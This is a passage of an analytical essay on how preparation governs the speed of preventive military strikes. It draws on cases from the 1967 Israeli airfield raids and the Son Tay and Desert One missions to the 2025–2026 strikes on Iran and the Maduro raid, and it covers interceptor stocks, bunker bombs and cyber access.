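
A bomber based in Missouri can threaten Tehran, but a Patriot battery has to be near an air base in Qatar to protect it. This may be why the January shortages mattered even though American bombers had reached Iran from the United States only seven months earlier.

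### The cost of staying ready

Iran remained a possible target after the first campaign ended, and the United States kept a large force nearby. On November 16, 2026, a third carrier, the *Theodore Roosevelt*, had just joined two others in the Middle East. The force in the Arabian Sea also included 13 destroyers and two cruisers, according to *Third US aircraft carrier arrives in the Middle East* (Finley and Toropin, 2026).

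These ships were also enforcing a blockade, so only part of their cost comes from keeping a strike possible. But any force of that size would strain the fleet about as much, whatever its orders.

The most direct drawback of putting forces in place early is that they are missing elsewhere. In August the Navy sent the *George Washington*, its carrier based in Japan, to relieve the *Lincoln*. This left the western Pacific without an American carrier while China was becoming more aggressive there (Associated Press, *US pulls last aircraft carrier in Asia as Trump focuses on Iran*, 2026). The *George Washington* was back under Pacific Fleet control by November 18. The reverse had happened in January, when neither a carrier sent to the Caribbean nor another in Asia was available for Iran.

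Crews wear out as well. The *Lincoln* spent a record of more than 240 days at sea without a break, and there were reports of mental health problems and supply shortages aboard, according to ABC News' *US military returns to 2 aircraft carriers in the Middle East* (2026). The *Ford* came home in May after a 326-day deployment that included a fire in one of its laundry spaces. It was the longest American carrier deployment since the Vietnam War, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists only two longer ones, in 1965 and 1973.

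The *Ford* then needed repairs that could take a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gerald R. Ford and Strike Group Arrive Home Ending Record Deployment*. The fire makes this an extreme case, but if every carrier spent 11 months away and 12 in maintenance, the Navy would need more than two ships to keep one deployed, even with no time for training.

Interceptors can wait in place without being used up, although a battery that guards a base in Kuwait cannot also guard one in Japan. Fighting uses them very quickly. By late July 2026 the United States had an estimated 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors, about a third of its prewar stock, according to CSIS figures in Stars and Stripes (2026). Its THAAD stock had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278.

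Park's CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds no good alternative to these two systems against ballistic missiles. Navy ships carry interceptors that can stop such missiles, but the ships are generally too far away. Park also warns that the shortage makes the United States less ready for a war with China.

Before the war, Caine had warned Trump that a major campaign would drastically deplete the stocks and that he saw no clear way to replace them quickly, according to The Times of Israel's *'Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s'*, which cites the New York Times. The United States received 172 new Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026 and had fired more than 1,000 by May, as reported in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years. CSIS expected the stocks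 to recover in 2029. Its estimate took account of a much larger defense budget and assumed that the war would not resume, but it did in July.

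## Weapons and cyber tools made for one target

Interceptors take years to replace, even though their makers already have a design and a production line. An attacker has to wait longer if no existing weapon can destroy the target, because it then needs a purpose-built weapon, one designed or adapted to defeat one target or a narrow class of targets. The bombs that Israel used against Egyptian runways in 1967 are an example.

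If a weapon takes longer to develop than the warning allows, its development determines how soon a strike can happen. Suppose an air force needs seven years to develop a bomb and learns of a bunker four years before it opens. The bomb will arrive three years late, even if everything else is ready. To finish on time, engineers would have to start three years before the bunker was discovered, so they would have to design for the kind of bunker they expected rivals to build.

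### The Massive Ordnance Penetrator

The United States began developing the bomb it later dropped on Fordow before Iran had started to build the plant. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American bunker bombs did not penetrate deeply enough, according to Parsch (2024), in *Boeing GBU-57/B MOP*. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency responded by starting work on a much heavier bomb, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator. The first tests took place in 2004, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015).

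The Air Force received its first bombs in September 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first batch of 30,000-pound bombs to Air Force*. Iran was building Fordow for much of that time. The table compares the bomb's history with the plant's. The plant's history comes mostly from Gordon's *Smackdown in Iran*, an account of the 2025 strike.

| Date | The bomb | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
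| 2004 | First tests | |
| 2006 | | Iran begins construction |
| 2007 | First explosive test, on the ground | |
| 2008–2010 | Flight tests | An American officer starts studying the site (2009) |
| September 2011 | First delivery | |
| Late 2011 | | Enrichment begins |
| 2014–2024 | More test drops and upgrades | Enrichment stops under the 2015 nuclear deal, then resumes |
| June 2025 | First use in combat | Twelve bombs hit the site |

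The military had ordered 20 bombs by late 2011 and spent about $314 million in all, according to International Business Times' *Air Force Receives Delivery of 30,000 Pound Bunker-Buster Bombs*. That is almost $16 million per bomb, including development.

Engineers kept changing the GBU-57 after delivery. B-2s dropped test bombs in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and four more in 2017 to check a set of upgrades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)*. Tests of a new fuze followed, with one against a tunnel in 2020, three drops in 2021 and 2022, and two full-scale tests in 2024. Delays in building realistic test targets held up the new fuze.

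Caine said that the program's modelers were at one time the country's biggest users of supercomputer time, and that the teams carried out "hundreds of test shots". Most of those shots were probably on a smaller scale, since he mentioned the drops of full-size bombs separately and the magazine lists only about a dozen such drops after 2014. A defense official said, "Obviously, we did not build Fordow in the United States and test it." The teams built a site that resembled the threat and used modeling for the rest.

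### Was the bomb built for Fordow?

Caine said all this testing had one purpose, to "kill this target". According to Defense.info's *From Development to Deployment* (2025), engineers designed the bomb specifically for "the Iran challenge", but the article's timeline starts in 2004, two years before Iran began digging at Fordow and five years before the Americans began studying the site. By 2009 the bomb was already in flight tests.

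The Air Force describes a "long-standing requirement" for a weapon against deeply buried sites in general. American planners could not have designed the bomb around a plant that did not yet exist, though they may well have had Iran in mind from the start, because its underground plant at Natanz became public in 2002.

The claim is more plausible for the later work, because the findings of the officers who studied Fordow could have shaped the upgrades and the choice of test targets. The United States therefore most likely began developing the bomb for a class of targets and then adapted it to one of them.

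The early start saved a lot of time. If the program had begun in 2009, along with the study of Fordow, and had taken the same seven years, the first bombs would have arrived in 2016, more than four years after Fordow started enriching uranium.

### What 14 bombs achieved

The B-2s dropped 12 of the bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. Caine reported that the bombs reached their aim points and exploded as designed, but published estimates of how far they set back Iran's nuclear program differ widely.

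| Source | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, first days | A delay of perhaps only months, with "low confidence" |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | A "devastating effect" |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |
| Senior defense official, July 10 | Full assessment still unfinished |

The first three come from Gordon's account and the last from Vergun (2025), in *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success*.

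Neither estimate of the delay is strong evidence. The first came within days of the attack, before analysts could have learned much about what had happened inside the mountain. The longer one came from the department that had carried out the strike and was publicly defending it.

The bombs could also have wrecked both plants without causing a long delay, because they could not destroy enriched uranium kept elsewhere. Iran kept some at Isfahan, a third site, which the United States attacked with cruise missiles instead of GBU-57s. A senior Israeli official believed this uranium had survived, though it might be buried and hard to reach. Satellite images had also shown trucks at Fordow's entrance days before the strike, and Gordon reports that nobody knew what they took away.

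The attack also used 14 bombs, much of a small stock. The number left is probably not the six implied by the Air Force's 2015 fact sheet, which lists 20 bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's history includes at least 11 test drops between 2014 and 2022, which brings the total dropped to at least 25. Either the Air Force bought more bombs or the test bombs came from a separate batch. Parsch mentions several production contracts and "at least 20" bombs, which fits both explanations.

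Replacing the bombs depends on a single manufacturer. According to Defense Industry Daily, the Air Force had no plans in 2015 to open the next contract to other companies, so Boeing would both redesign and build the bomb. After one night's use, building more of a purpose-built weapon can therefore become the longest remaining task again, even though the design is complete.

### The bomb that took weeks

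American engineers built another bunker bomb, the GBU-28, in a few weeks during the 1991 Gulf War. The defense analyst Kopp (2005) gives a detailed account in *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*.

In late October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, planners at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began studying 11 ways of attacking deep bunkers. They concluded that nothing would be ready by January 15, when war was likely to start. After the air campaign began, some Iraqi bunkers survived direct hits. Engineers from the Air Force and Lockheed started work on a new bomb in late January, and commanders approved the final design in mid-February.

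The Air Force dropped one test bomb on February 24. Three days later a transport aircraft delivered two more to Saudi Arabia, and within five hours of its landing F-111 bombers were carrying them to Iraq. The first bomb missed. The second hit a bunker near the al-Taji air base, outside Baghdad, and smoke came out of an air vent seven seconds later.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says the whole effort took 28 days, while Kopp counts two weeks from the decision to go ahead. Counting from the October study would make it four months. The laboratory also says the bomb helped bring Iraq "to its knees", which is doubtful because the bomb's only hit came hours before the ceasefire.

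Using existing parts saved the most time. Machinists made the bomb's body from surplus army gun barrels. The nose came from a bunker bomb already in production, and Texas Instruments modified an existing guidance kit. Existing bombers could carry the finished bomb. If any of these parts had needed a new design, two weeks would hardly have been enough.

The war also made people willing to take risks. Machinists worked around the clock, and officials left most of the paperwork until later. Texas Instruments shortened a wind-tunnel program to one week when it could have taken two years. New American bombs usually went through about 30 test drops, but the GBU-28 had only one.

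The GBU-28's job was also simpler. The Iraqi bunkers lay under 30 to 50 feet of earth and a two-foot concrete slab. Fordow is inside a mountain, and the GBU-57's fuze is meant to detonate it about 200 feet underground. The GBU-28 weighed 4,700 pounds, less than a sixth as much as the GBU-57, so a fighter-bomber could carry it.

A preventive attacker could not count on the same conditions. The United States and its allies already controlled the sky over Iraq, and the crew that hit the bunker found it only on their third pass. An attacker who depends on surprise may get just one. A weapon that misses half the time in its first use is acceptable in the sixth week of a war, when crews can try again the next night, but much less so in a strike that must work the first time.

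### A cyber weapon for the same mountain

While the Air Force was receiving its first GBU-57s, American intelligence agencies were also developing a computer worm to destroy the electronics at Fordow. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016), a New York Times report, dates the project to about 2009. The agencies sped up the work in 2012 and 2013 as Iran installed more than 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They put it aside when Iran slowed enrichment during nuclear talks. The worm would have followed an American and Israeli cyberattack that had destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

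A bomb can be stored for years and remain usable against any bunker of the right kind, but a cyber tool usually depends on access to one particular network and on current knowledge of how that network is connected. If the hackers are not already inside when a crisis starts, they have to break in while the defenders are most alert.

They can also lose access that took them years to gain. The owner may install a software update, change the passwords or replace the equipment, often without knowing that anyone had broken in. In the formula for remaining preparation, a finished task may then go from zero back to months, and the attacker may not find out until someone checks.

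Using the tool can also end its usefulness. Defenders who discover how an attack worked can repair the weakness and warn other owners of the same equipment. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary on the American raid in Venezuela in January 2026, lists this risk among the reasons not to use such a tool, because lasting access may be more useful for watching a rival than for one night's disruption.

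### Nitro Zeus

The worm was a narrower project than Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. Nitro Zeus began under President George W. Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when President Obama's aides thought he lacked a credible military plan for Iran and feared that Israel would attack and draw the United States in.

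At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars, officials told Mazzetti and Sanger. As part of the preparation, American operators placed software implants in Iranian networks. Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks, would have carried out the attack. A unit of the National Security Agency was responsible for getting into the networks and keeping access.

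The United States shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran carried out its side of the 2015 nuclear deal. In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack* (2016), Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, asked what had happened to the implants. He doubted that Washington had told Iran where they were, and thought it had more likely left them in place than erased them. He was guessing, but the state of the implants affects how quickly an attack could be launched. Ten years later, a paper plan from 2015 would need revision, but implants that nobody had maintained since then would probably be useless, and the operators would have to break in again.

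The documentary *Zero Days* uncovered the plan, and the Times confirmed its outline through separate interviews, which is good evidence that the preparation took place. The United States never carried out the attack, so no one knows how well it would have worked. The planners had only a sketchy picture of how Iran's networks were connected, and they warned that turning off a power grid is easier than restarting it.

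### Volt Typhoon

American agencies believe China has made similar preparations against the United States. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major US bases. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, concludes with "high confidence" that the hackers are preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

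The agencies infer this purpose from the hackers' behavior. Spies usually look for secrets, but Volt Typhoon chose targets such as water utilities and, once inside, did little besides study the networks and keep its access. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, with only medium confidence, about communications between the United States and Asia. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) connects the preparations to a possible conflict over Taiwan.

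Bamber and Shelley date the campaign from mid-2021, but some of it must be older, because by February 2024 the agencies had found signs of access lasting at least five years. During that time the hackers repeatedly returned to the same organizations to make sure they could still get in. According to the security company Dragos, cited in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, another group appears to specialize in breaking in and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

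Exposure has not stopped the hackers. After American authorities broke up one of their networks in early 2024, they came to rely more on another. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen have since notified hundreds of victims and warn that the count is incomplete. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told reporters that there are sites "we will never find". Dragos sells protection against such intrusions, so it has an interest in the threat, but Lee seems credible when he says that several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers, while many water utilities will probably never be able to.

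If the agencies are right about the purpose, China has already spent years on the slowest part of a cyberattack. Its leaders could probably order some disruption at short notice, but they could be much less certain which footholds would still work, since network owners keep finding and closing some of them.

### What officials say about 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently become more open about using cyber operations in its strikes. Several officials told reporters that American operators had disrupted Iranian air defenses during the June 2025 attack, according to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). No Iranian missile battery engaged the American aircraft. Gordon lists other possible reasons, including earlier Israeli attacks, the difficulty of detecting stealth aircraft and an Iranian decision to hold fire, so it is unclear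 how much the cyber operation contributed.

American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, during a blackout in Caracas. Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", and Caine said Cyber Command and other organizations had helped to clear the way. A Cyber Command spokesperson told Axios only that the command was "proud to support" the operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). The Record later received an almost identical statement about the 2025 strikes on Iran.

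*Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) cites anonymous officials who said that a cyberattack had cut the power and had also allowed it to come back on. If so, American operators had made progress on the problem that worried the Nitro Zeus planners. But CyberScoop points out that an influential early report of a cyberattack offered no forensic or technical evidence. RUSI notes that the raid also relied on jamming and on bombs that short-circuit power lines, and that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years.

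RUSI argues more broadly that bombs are more predictable than cyberattacks once a military operation is under way. Jamming or bombing could have disabled Venezuela's air defenses whether or not the power was on. On this view, a missing cyber tool will seldom delay a strike, because commanders can use something else or accept more risk. They had no such alternative to the GBU-57 at Fordow. Cyber access is more likely to determine how soon leaders can act when they want to avoid open force, as with the worm for Fordow.

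Officials nevertheless present cyber operations as a routine part of planning. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in early 2026 that the military now treats them "just like we would a kinetic capability", such as bombs or missiles. After the attack on Iran that February, Caine listed Cyber Command among the "first movers", according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026).

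Israel's intelligence services had spent years gaining access to Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile phone networks, and that day they used both to confirm that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead, according to Financial Times reporting summarized by Uren (2026) in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*. About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet across the country. Uren argues that years of work were therefore useful for only a few hours, though he doubts that Iran ordered the shutdown solely because of the hacking. Israeli sources also said that such surveillance is less useful in wartime, when people abandon their routines.

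The American effort may have lasted longer. Caine described cyber operations as continuing through the first 57 hours, according to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*. Uren questions how much they achieved after the opening attack, and Caine did not say.

Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for cyber support. She said she would not generalize from them to a conflict with China. Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defenses before June 2025, and nobody outside Venezuela knew how many of Venezuela's air defenses still worked.

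## Rehearsing the strike

A strike can fail even if every aircraft, bomb and cyber tool works, if the people using them have never worked together. A written plan might allow 20 minutes for a tanker to refuel eight fighters, but nobody knows whether that is enough until eight crews have tried it at night. Rehearsal exposes errors in timing and fuel while planners can still correct them. It also gets units that normally train apart used to one another, and lets leaders learn what the force can do before they decide whether to use it.

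Rehearsals differ in how much of the operation they include. In a tabletop exercise, planners talk through the operation with maps or models, and some of them play the enemy. This is cheap and easy to keep secret, but crews don't practice flying. In a partial rehearsal, crews practice one piece of the operation, such as refueling or breaking through a door. In a full-scale or dress rehearsal, the whole force carries out the operation in order and at full speed. Commanders can see how a delay in one unit affects the others only in a full-scale rehearsal.

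### Son Tay, 1970

American forces used all of these methods before raiding Son Tay, a prison camp 23 miles west of Hanoi, to free American prisoners of war. *The Son Tay Raid* (Segelhorst, 2022) describes how planners tested several ideas in wargames while the CIA built a precise model of the camp from aerial photographs. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan on July 31, 1970, and the force gathered in Florida in early August.

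Soldiers first practiced shooting at night and breaching walls. Aircrews spent 1,017 hours in the air learning to fly airplanes and helicopters in the same formation without using their radios. The air and ground forces then rehearsed together more than 170 times, sometimes six times in 24 hours, with live ammunition and a mock-up of the camp made from lumber and cloth.

President Nixon approved the raid on November 18, and it began within three days. One helicopter landed 22 men at the wrong compound. Another group took over their job, as the force had rehearsed. The raiders' worst injury was a broken ankle. But the cells were empty, because North Vietnam had already moved the prisoners.

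### Desert One, 1980

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took the Americans there hostage. Under the rescue plan that American officers eventually chose, helicopters would first fly at night from an aircraft carrier to a remote site in Iran, which the officers called Desert One, to refuel from C-130 transport aircraft and pick up the rescue troops.

Major General James Vaught, who led the task force, had no special operations experience. To preserve secrecy, his superiors did not let him use an existing organization, so he assembled a team from widely scattered units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One*.

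Six senior officers led by Admiral James Holloway later reviewed the mission. Their *Rescue Mission Report* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980), better known as the Holloway report, concluded that almost all the necessary aircraft and equipment existed on the day of the seizure, but that the United States had no realistic chance of carrying out the rescue until the end of March, almost five months later. Creating and training a new force took much of that time, although the planners also lacked intelligence and kept changing the plan. Two weeks of rehearsal, as in the earlier invented case, would therefore be enough only for crews who already know one another and the kind of mission.

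The first combined exercise, in December, went badly because the helicopter crews had trouble navigating at night, so the task force replaced nine pilots. After further exercises, the force could launch at seven days' notice by March 28. But it never held a full rehearsal, mainly because commanders feared a leak. The closest it came to rehearsing the meeting at Desert One was an exercise in mid-April with two C-130s and four helicopters.

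Eight helicopters took off on April 24, and the plan required six working ones at Desert One. One crew landed early after a warning of rotor failure. Another lost key instruments in a dust cloud and turned back. A third reached the site with a broken hydraulic pump. With five usable helicopters left, the commanders called off the mission, and President Carter agreed. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a C-130, killing eight men.

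The review group believed that a dress rehearsal would probably have exposed weaknesses in command. Desert One had no recognizable command post, and some pilots did not know the people giving them orders. But the group concluded that better command at the site would not have changed the outcome. It blamed the abort on dust and an unexpectedly high rate of helicopter failures.

One dress rehearsal might not have revealed the shortage of helicopters. Suppose, for illustration, that each helicopter had an 80 percent chance of arriving in working order, independently of the others. At least six of eight would then arrive about 80 percent of the time, so the force would probably pass a single rehearsal, and its commanders might wrongly conclude that eight were enough. With ten helicopters, the chance of at least six arriving would rise to about 97 percent. Maintenance records from hundreds of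 flights are a better guide to this risk than one rehearsal. *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memo from Odom to his superior at the White House, says the review group used such records to argue for ten.

A rehearsal in poor visibility might have helped more. The pilot who turned back later said he would have continued if he had known the air was clear at Desert One, but the helicopters were keeping radio silence. C-130s could also have guided them through the dust, as C-130s had guided the helicopters flying to Son Tay. Odom called the decision to go without such guides "wholly inexcusable". He also admitted that he had encouraged confidence in the operation after seeing too little of the rehearsals.

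One member of the review group, Leroy Manor, had commanded the Son Tay raid. His experience may have inclined the group to favor dress rehearsals, but it also gave them firsthand knowledge of what rehearsals could achieve. All the members agreed that no single change would have guaranteed success.

### The reforms

The review group recommended a permanent counterterrorist task force with its own staff and some assigned units, so that the next commander would not have to start from nothing. It also asked the Joint Chiefs to consider creating a panel of experienced officers to examine secret plans. Senior officers fiercely resisted a permanent force, according to Weapons and Warfare, but the military set up the Joint Special Operations Command in December 1980.

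Congress went further after problems in several other missions during the 1980s. It created a joint command to keep special operations forces ready for combat, and the Pentagon established it as US Special Operations Command in April 1987, according to *Special Operations Forces* (1994), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The Army also formed a permanent unit from helicopter crews who had trained for a second rescue attempt, now the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment.

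### Waiting to capture Maduro

The 160th probably flew the helicopters that carried American troops to Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas on January 3, 2026, although the Pentagon has not confirmed this. The troops had practiced for months, using a replica of Maduro's house. They also practiced blowing open a steel door, though they did not need to do so during the raid. Trump said the breach took 47 seconds on average in rehearsal, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*.

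The force was ready about a month before the operation began. Most of the dates below come from General Caine's account in Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026), and the approval date comes from a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A small CIA team in Venezuela starts tracking Maduro |
| Early December | The force is ready |
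| December 25 | A possible date passes without a raid |
| About December 30 | Trump approves the raid, but planners advise waiting for better weather |
| January 2, 10:46 p.m. | Trump gives the final order |
| January 3, 1:01 a.m. | Helicopters land at the compound |
| January 3, 3:29 a.m. | The force is back over the sea with Maduro |

The helicopters landed two hours and 15 minutes after the order. Aircraft struck sooner, bombing Venezuelan air defenses while the helicopters were on their way.

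Weather explains only the last four days of the wait. Trump's advisers told Axios that they had hoped for months that Maduro would step down voluntarily, and Trump spoke to him about a week before the raid. Caine said that commanders were also looking for a day when they could surprise the defenders and limit harm to civilians. In the terms of the formula, the remaining preparation was close to zero throughout December, and the delay came almost entirely from the decision. Because the force was ready, Trump could use a short break in the clouds that a force needing a week's notice would have missed.

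Only some of this applies to preventive strikes, because the capture was a raid. Bomber crews don't have to find their way through a house or bring a prisoner out alive, but they do have to coordinate with tankers, escorts and the units that disable air defenses. Caine said that more than 150 aircraft from about 20 bases and ships took part in the raid, and a large air attack needs the same kind of coordinated timing.

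In *Spec Ops*, William McRaven, a former head of US Special Operations Command, defines a special operation as one carried out by forces trained, equipped and supported for a specific target. This definition covers some air strikes as well as raids, including the 1942 bombing of Tokyo by ordinary airmen under James Doolittle. The B-2 attack on Fordow in June 2025 also fits it well, but a campaign against a thousand targets does not, since crews could never rehearse each attack separately. Repetition is one of McRaven's six principles of success, but he based his theory on eight famous operations, so it can't show how often well-rehearsed missions fail.

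### Practice runways in the Negev

Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967 is an older example of a rehearsed strike by regular combat pilots. They destroyed most of Egypt's air force, much of it on the ground. Popular accounts credit years of planning, practice on mock airfields and a special bomb, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

*Airpower in 20th Century* confirms that Israel had planned the attacks on enemy airfields in minute detail before the war, under the code name Moked ("focus"). How long the planning took is less certain. MiGFlug's *Three Air Forces Destroyed Before Lunch* quotes Mordechai Hod, who commanded the air force in the war, as speaking of "sixteen years of planning", but it dates the plan to the early 1960s, under Hod's predecessor, Ezer Weizman. Hod was probably including earlier work on the same problem.

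The evidence for the rehearsals comes from popular history. Pilots flew repeated missions against mock Egyptian airfields in the Negev Desert, according to The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War*. CBN's *Israel’s ‘Operation Focus’* describes more than a decade of training. Runways are fairly easy to imitate because they are flat, visible from the air and much alike everywhere, while a plant inside a mountain, such as Fordow, is much harder to copy.

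The evidence is weakest for the details of the bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Operation Focus* describes a French-Israeli prototype with a rocket that drove the warhead through the pavement before it exploded. Repair crews had to remove the broken section before they could fill the hole underneath, which took longer than filling an ordinary crater. CBN confirms that the Israelis planned to bomb the runways first, so that aircraft could not take off, but it does not confirm how the bomb worked.

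The crisis that led to the war lasted about three weeks, which was too short for Israel to have designed the bomb and trained its pilots to this standard. How much practice contributed to the success is much harder to judge, because the Egyptians were also taken by surprise.

### Israel's flight across Syria

In March 2025, three months before it attacked Iran, Israel held something close to a dress rehearsal for a preventive strike. One night, dozens of fighters loaded with bombs flew across Syria to its northeastern tip, then returned home. A senior air force official says in *The Israeli Air Force's defining moment that brought Iran to its knees* (Ilnai, 2025) that the purpose was to practice the whole operation at least once over a distance comparable to the flight to Iran.

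The air force had already practiced parts of the plan inside and outside Israeli airspace. It had finished the plan by January and aimed to be fully ready in April. The March flight therefore took place when preparations were nearly complete but there was still time to change the plan.

A long flight with full loads can show whether aircraft burn as much fuel as planners expect and whether large formations stay on schedule. But this one could not show how crews would cope with Iran's air defenses, because Israel had destroyed most of Syria's a few months earlier. Israeli planners could also learn little from one night about the later days of a campaign, and they expected to operate over Iran for 7 to 14 days in a row.

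In late 2024, inspectors found that many older Israeli jets could fly short missions to Gaza or Lebanon but were not ready for repeated flights of 930 miles each way, according to Ynet's *Israeli Air Force raced to ready aging jets*. Manufacturers no longer made some of the parts, so Israel asked other countries for some spares and 3D-printed others. Some crucial parts arrived only a day or two before the attack. For some of these jets, maintenance may have remained unfinished longer than training.

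Several fighters and tankers developed faults in the air during the war, but Israel lost no crewed aircraft. Its officers had expected to lose at least one. Both articles rely heavily on Israeli officers' accounts of their own success, so they are better evidence of what the air force practiced than of how much the practice helped.

### What rehearsal costs

A rehearsal can give the plan away, and a rival may also mistake it for a real attack. When Ilnai asked whether the Iranians had seen the March flight, the official replied that they already knew Israel was preparing to attack. Israel could accept the risk of exposure because it mainly needed to hide the date and the details. The 1980 rescuers had to hide the whole operation, since any warning might have led the captors to move or kill the hostages. According to the Joint Task Force's *Hostage Rescue*, a paper written before the attempt,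 secrecy might last only another two to six weeks. It held until the aircraft had left Iran.

The Son Tay raid suggests that a force can rehearse fully and still keep its target secret. Most of the raiders learned where they were going only about five hours before takeoff. The Holloway group judged that the benefits of a full rehearsal in 1980 would have outweighed the added risk of a leak. But the Son Tay ground force had only 56 men, and secrecy is harder to keep when hundreds of aircraft take part.

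Practice also wears out aircraft and takes them away from other missions. Israel was already fighting on several fronts, so it did much of its preparation for Iran in maintenance workshops. It also armed some aircraft well in advance, which made them unavailable for other missions.

Skills fade unless crews keep practicing. By the summer of 1980, Vaught had a second rescue force of 2,477 people and 136 aircraft. In *SNOWBIRD Training and Preparation Program*, he estimated that the force could launch within three weeks of receiving the necessary intelligence, but warned of a substantial delay if it lost its proficiency. He asked for $34.3 million to fund the project through September. Without firm intelligence, the force had to prepare for several versions of the rescue.

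The target can also change after crews have learned it, most clearly at Son Tay, where the cells were empty. In 2025 Iran moved more air defense batteries toward its western border as tension grew, and by June it had about 15 there. Israeli intelligence officers had to keep tracking them so planners could adjust the routes. A replica creates a similar risk, because its builders copy any error in the intelligence and the troops then practice with it.

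Even an accurate rehearsal helps only if commanders act on what they learn. Before the British raid on the German-held port of Saint-Nazaire in 1942, the navy's only dress rehearsal showed how difficult the plan was, according to The Objective Standard's summary of McRaven's account. The plan sent 257 commandos from eight units against 11 main targets, and most of the men had not met before the final weeks of training. The British went ahead and put the port's dry dock out of action for the rest of the war, but the Germans killed or captured many of the raiders.

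## How much of a strike's speed preparation explains

Preparation should make a strike faster, but a single operation can't show by how much. Estimates of how long a strike takes would range from a month, based only on the GBU-28, to 15 years, based only on Fordow. A better test is to compare operations that began with different amounts of preparation.

The table below covers eight operations. Four were mainly preventive: Osirak, the Syrian reactor, and the American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Three answered an attack that had already happened, and one was a hostage rescue. Trigger-to-strike time runs from the event that prompted the operation (the trigger) to the first impact or, at Entebbe, the first landing. The columns for plans and forces show what the attacker had at the trigger, while those for rehearsal and special weapons show what it had by the time it struck. A blank cell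 means the answer is unknown or too uncertain to give.

| Operation | Plan on the shelf | Forces in place | Rehearsal | Special weapon | Trigger to strike | Order to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entebbe rescue, July 3, 1976 | No | No | Yes | No | 6½ days from the hijacking | Under 8 hours |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 7, 1981 | No | No | Yes | No | About 5 years from Iraq's purchase of the reactor | |
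| Libya, April 15, 1986 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | 10 days from a bombing in Berlin | |
| Afghanistan, October 7, 2001 | For limited strikes only | Partly | | No | 26 days from September 11 | |
| Syrian reactor, September 6, 2007 | No | Yes | | No | About 6 months from the first photographs of its interior | Under a day |
| Syrian air base, April 7, 2017 | Yes | Yes | | No | Under 3 days from a chemical attack | About 4½ hours |
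| US attack on Iran, June 22, 2025 | Yes | Mostly | | Yes | 9 days from Israel's first attack | A few hours |
| US-Israeli attack on Iran, February 28, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | | 45 days from January 14, when Trump held back | 9 hours 37 minutes, to launch |

Three of these operations began with a plan and most of the forces in place: Libya, the Syrian air base and the US attack of June 2025. Each took ten days or less. The other five lacked a plan, forces in place or both. Four of them took between 26 days and about five years, while the fifth, Entebbe, was quick despite having neither.

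One would expect that pattern if preparation set the pace, but urgency follows nearly the same pattern. President Reagan wanted to answer the Berlin bombing, which killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman, while the connection was still obvious. Israel had years before Iraq's reactor could start up. A government without a deadline will usually take longer, even if its air force is ready. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of preparation from that of urgency.

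Choosing the trigger for a preventive strike is also partly a matter of judgment. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is missing from the table because it had no clear trigger. According to Israel Hayom's *Operation Rising Lion was in the works for a year, IDF says*, the Israeli military prepared for more than 12 months while fighting on other fronts, and rationed ammunition to have enough for Iran. It chose the date based on Iran's progress toward nuclear weapons and a larger missile force, which was gradual and so gives no single day to count from.

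### Why the last interval is always short

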